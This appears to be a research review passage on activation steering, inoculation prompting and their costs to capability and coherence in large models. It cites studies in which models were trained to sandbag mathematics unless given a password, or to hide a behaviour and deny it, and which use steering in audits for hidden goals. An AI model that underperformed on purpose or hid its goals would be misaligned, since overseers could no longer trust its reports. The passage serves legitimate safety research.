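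Weak steering can also make a model less coherent. In the 7B model trained on insecure code, incoherent answers rose from 19% without steering to 55% at strength 1, then fell to 3% at strength 5. These are single runs, and the other three datasets don't show the same rise. Still, Tang and colleagues' flat coherence curves may not hold for every kind of training data.

Inoculation prompting improved more with model size than steering did, preventing about twice as much of the spread at 32B as at 7B. Braun and colleagues also found that prompting improved more with scale than steering when they used both to control summaries. At 32B, the prompt prevented less of the spread than steering but preserved far more of the narrow task. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found no significant difference on MMLU, or on the harder science questions of GPQA, between models fine-tuned with and without the prompt,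 so a low MMLU cost is not a reason to prefer steering.

A prompt can only inoculate against something that it can make the model do. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on Llama 3.1 70B with its parameters rounded to four bits. They trained it on 50,000 French answers encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't write in the cipher when told to. Preventative steering performed well, so it can still separate two learned behaviors in a 70B model.

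Preventative steering didn't work in every large model. Riché and colleagues used it while training the base version of Gemma 2 27B to write in capitals, but it failed to suppress sycophancy, the trait they wanted to keep out. Across their nine experiments, on models from 7B to 70B, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best compromises among existing methods, but with wide margins of error. The experiments differ in traits and training data as well as model size, so they don't show whether the compromise gets better or worse as models grow.

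## Steering experiments on large and commercial models

Most researchers who steer models above 14 billion parameters don't steer a smaller version for comparison, so their experiments show how much capability a large model can lose, but not whether larger models lose less. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering strong enough to restore honesty lowered MMLU accuracy by as much as 16 points. A more selective method cut the loss to about 3 points, but had a somewhat weaker effect on honesty. Anthropic has also steered its commercial Claude models, but has published less about any resulting loss of capability or coherence.

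### Correcting only the tokens that need it

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can undo a malicious system prompt. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to lie, or to be cold towards people in distress, and then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion.

To find the steering direction, they had each model answer dozens of prompts under good and bad instructions and averaged the activations over each answer. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Like ITI's probes, the classifier supplies a direction. It also supplies a boundary, with activations from honest (or compassionate) answers mostly above it and the others mostly below. A token's projection is the dot product of its activation with the unit-length direction,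 which measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

The researchers compared three methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token:

new projection = old projection + α × (average for good answers − average for bad answers)

The other two methods leave a token alone unless its projection is below the boundary. Steer-to-target-projection (StTP) moves all such tokens to one target:

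new projection = average for good answers + α × standard deviation of good answers

Steer-to-mirror-projection (StMP) moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

new projection = old projection + 2α × (boundary − old projection)

Suppose good answers average 4, bad answers average −4, the boundary is at 0, and StTP's target is 6. With α = 1 for the other two methods, three tokens would move as follows.

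| Old projection | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 5 |

Uniform steering pushes the third token far beyond the normal range, although that token needed no correction. The researchers used much larger values of α to steer Llama toward honesty. Uniform steering moved every token by four times the gap between good and bad answers, and StTP's target was 36 standard deviations above the average good answer. The standard deviation describes averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, so 36 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds.

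### What selectivity saves in a 70B model

Herbster and colleagues tried steering at every layer, at several strengths. They kept the setting that restored the most honesty or compassion while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its level under a good prompt. The high coherence scores below are partly a result of that rule. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B rated each answer from 0 to 100. Without steering, Llama 3.3 70B scored 82.2% on MMLU.

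| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU points lost | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Malicious prompt, uniform | 75 | 89 | 13 | 78 | 87 | 7 |
| Malicious prompt, StTP | 77 | 87 | 16 | 75 | 91 | 4 |
| Malicious prompt, StMP | 62 | 89 | 3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

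The uniform results show that a 70B model can lose a lot of capability. Sprejer and colleagues found that Auto Steer also substantially lowered the same model's MMLU accuracy. Yu and colleagues' steering barely affected Llama 3.1 70B, but they steered only one token, whereas Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including those in the prompt.

Selectivity helped with compassion. StTP lowered MMLU by about 4 points, compared with 7 for uniform steering, and restored almost as much compassion (50 points compared with 53). For honesty, StTP and uniform steering had the same effect within the margin of error, but StTP lowered MMLU more. StMP lowered MMLU by about 10 points less than uniform steering, but it restored 38 points of honesty instead of 51. Uniform steering weakened to match StMP's effect on honesty would still lower MMLU by about 10 points if the loss is proportional to the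 effect, or about 7 if the loss grows with the square of the effect. On that estimate, selectivity accounts for 4 to 6 points of the 10-point difference, and the weaker effect accounts for the rest. All three methods steered the same model, so model size explains none of the difference.

StTP did badly on honesty in Llama because tokens from ordinary text often projected below the honesty boundary, so StTP treated them as dishonest and moved them all the way to its distant target. StMP barely moves a token that is just below the boundary. In Qwen3.6-27B, StTP lost at most 0.6 MMLU points under honesty steering, though it also restored a smaller share of the honesty (35 of 63 points, compared with 53 of 69 in Llama). Llama, the larger model, lost far more, but the two models come from different families, and the position of the boundary explains the gap better than size does.

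MMLU is also an easy test for a selective method, because its questions are harmless and the method should stay mostly off while the model answers them. A good score shows that the method recognised ordinary text, but it is only weak evidence of how well the model works while being corrected. The coherence scores come from answers that did need correcting. On these scores, the selective methods did better than uniform steering for compassion but no better for honesty.

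Steering only the model's answer was much less effective than steering the prompt as well. With uniform steering, leaving the prompt unsteered lowered honesty from 75 to 38 and raised coherence only from 89 to 91. Herbster and colleagues think steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts its answer. If so, much of the effect comes from changing how the model processes its instructions, and the results may not apply to CAA, which does not steer the prompt.

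### A third trait and a harder test

The researchers later tested the methods on toxicity, a trait they had not used during development. They used a malicious prompt to instruct the model to insult people. Uniform steering at strength 3 raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, with a coherence score of 91. StTP raised non-toxicity to 83, with a coherence score of 94.

They measured the cost with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares two models' answers to ordinary requests. The steered model was compared with the same model without steering, so it should win about half the time if steering does no damage. StTP won 44 to 51% of comparisons across all its strengths. Uniform steering won 37% at strength 1 and 6% at strength 3, the strength that had restored the trait. The two tests used slightly different layers (26 for toxicity and 29 for AlpacaEval), so this is only approximately an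 equal-effect comparison, but it strongly favours StTP. It also shows that a coherence score of 91 guarantees little about answer quality, since the same steering almost always lost on ordinary requests.

On honesty, StMP won 42% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while StTP and uniform steering each won about 9%. Those two methods had lost 13 to 16 points on MMLU, which sounds much milder.

The steering effect and the loss of capability appear to have increased together between the paper's first version and its revision. In the first version, from April 2026, both selective methods kept all three benchmarks close to normal. Steering raised Llama's honesty rate from 51% to between 58 and 65% on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In the revised version, steering raised the rate from 54% to between 76 and 81%, but StTP lowered the MMLU score by 16 points.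 The earlier method may have preserved capability partly because its steering effect was weaker.

### Repetition over a long conversation

Damage from steering can build up over a conversation without showing in single answers. In the first version of the paper, Herbster and colleagues had a second copy of Llama play a distressed user for ten turns while they steered the assistant towards compassion. They counted a sentence as reused if its meaning closely matched that of a sentence from an earlier turn.

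| Llama 3.3 70B | Sentences reused by the last turn | Compassion, first to last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 45% | 80 → 75 |
| Uniform | 85% | 79 → 75 |
| StTP | 60% | 75 → 75 |
| StMP | 40% | 70 → 55 |

Under uniform steering, coherence fell from 90 to 70, although the first answer had looked fine. With the other methods, coherence stayed above 85. StMP produced the least repetition, but its steering effect also faded, so this result does not show that it would repeat less at equal effect. StTP was the better compromise because it kept compassion steady with a moderate increase in repetition.

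The revised version doubled the number of conversations to 40 and measured repetition inside each answer. The share of repeated four-word sequences rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform steering, rose less with StTP, and stayed stable with StMP. In honesty conversations, which lasted five turns, the share was below 5% with every method. Steering a large model for a long time therefore degrades its answers more for some traits than for others, and a study that scores only first answers will miss some of this degradation.

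### Concept injection in Llama 3.1 405B

In one attempt to steer a 405-billion-parameter model, no steering strength both worked and left the text readable. The attempt repeated an Anthropic experiment in which researchers added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In the original experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 immediately named the concept and stayed coherent in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

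An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B with vectors for love and for capital letters, mostly at layer 84 of 126. None of the 400 trials succeeded. With the vector for capital letters, the output was coherent at strengths below about 11 but didn't mention the concept. At higher strengths it included the concept but was gibberish made largely of the word "caps". With the vector for love, the output became incoherent at a lower strength. Trying smaller steps in strength around the point where coherence was lost didn't help, nor did steering at three other layers.

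This resembles the closed window that *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts for capable models, and it is a reason not to assume that size protects coherence. But noticing and reporting an injected concept is a much stranger task than being more honest, and Llama may fail at it for reasons unrelated to damage. The researcher tried only two concepts and ran the model with its parameters rounded to 8 bits, which might have disturbed the activations. The researcher guesses that Anthropic's post-training explains the difference. No smaller Llama went through the same full test, so the results don't show how the breaking point changes with model size.

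### Feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

Activation steering requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for commercial models, so evidence about these models comes from their developers. In an early example, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, adding each one at nine strengths from −20 to 20.

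MMLU accuracy stayed near its normal level at steering strengths between −5 and 5 for all 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports a similar range for PubMedQA, a test based on medical research.

The 29 features might share a limit because the size of the push matters more than its direction once steering is strong, but the experiment is too coarse to establish this. It tested only nine strengths over a wide range, so features that break down at quite different strengths could look alike. The researchers also estimated each score from ten sampled answers per question. This added enough noise to make the curves fluctuate even near zero strength, so a loss of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

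Steering also had other side effects well within the safe range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering with a feature about immigration increased them by 3.9%. An unchanged MMLU score therefore doesn't show that the model's other opinions are unchanged.

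Some features had the intended effect. Adding a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. In preliminary experiments, prompting had a mix of intended and unintended effects similar to that of steering.

Anthropic ran this experiment only on Claude 3 Sonnet, and it doesn't disclose the model's parameter count. The range from −5 to 5 is in raw steering strength, so it can't be compared with ranges from other models. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated steering better than a 7B model would have.

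### Honesty steering in later Claude models

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Claude models lie less. (Wang, Chen and colleagues, who developed ACT, are a different group.) Four of the five tests used Claude Sonnet 3.7 or fine-tuned versions of it, and the fifth used a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5. In one test, the model gave wrong answers when the user seemed to want the information for harm. In another, the researchers had trained the model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password.

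Fine-tuning on examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt raised it to 65%. Steering also raised honesty, but by less than the best prompts and fine-tuning did. Preventative steering, which added a dishonesty vector during the honesty fine-tuning, also did not beat prompting.

The main results include no general capability benchmark for the steered models, but two findings give indirect evidence of how steering affected capability. In one, models judged whether a transcript contained a lie. The researchers scored this with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing earns 0.5. Unsteered models averaged 0.82 and steered ones 0.54. Steering towards honesty left the models close to chance at recognising dishonesty, which looks like a severe loss of capability on a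 closely related task.

Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the activations, with results more favourable to large models. The noise worked extremely well in the password test, which counted a model as honest only if it solved nearly as many problems as it could with the password. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could therefore evidently still write out solutions to mathematics problems while noise disturbed a middle layer.

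That scoring rule complicates the comparison with prompting. In the password test and the harmful-request test, a model that steering had made incapable would count as dishonest, so some of steering's poor results could come from lost capability rather than a weak effect on honesty. The steering method was also basic. Wang and colleagues derived the vector from one pair of texts and applied it at the middle layer at strengths between 1 and 2. Herbster and colleagues used far more training text and searched all 80 layers of Llama, which may be why their honesty steering looks much stronger. Wang and colleagues warn that honesty may be an unusually hard concept to steer and that more development could improve the results.

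### Steering as a tool for safety tests

Wang and colleagues say that steering has already been useful in alignment audits of frontier models, where investigators look for hidden goals or deceptive behaviour. Damage from steering is more tolerable in an audit than in a public service, because an investigator may need only one revealing answer and can discard the garbled ones. Users of a steered service would receive every answer, over long conversations and on every kind of task.

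AuditBench is a benchmark for investigating models that developers have trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. When Herbster and colleagues gave an automated investigator their selective honesty steering, it found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91% of cases in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. Both tools steered the same 70B models, so the difference in their results must come from the vector and the method.

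Capability loss matters more when the test depends on how well the steered model performs. Herbster and colleagues had copies of Llama play *Among Us*, a game in which impostors try to deceive the other players, and steered only the impostors towards honesty. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The researchers left out uniform steering because impostors made less capable by it would also lose more often. The same objection applies to StTP, which lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty. StMP lowered the score by only about 3 points, so its result is better evidence that the impostors lost because they were honest.
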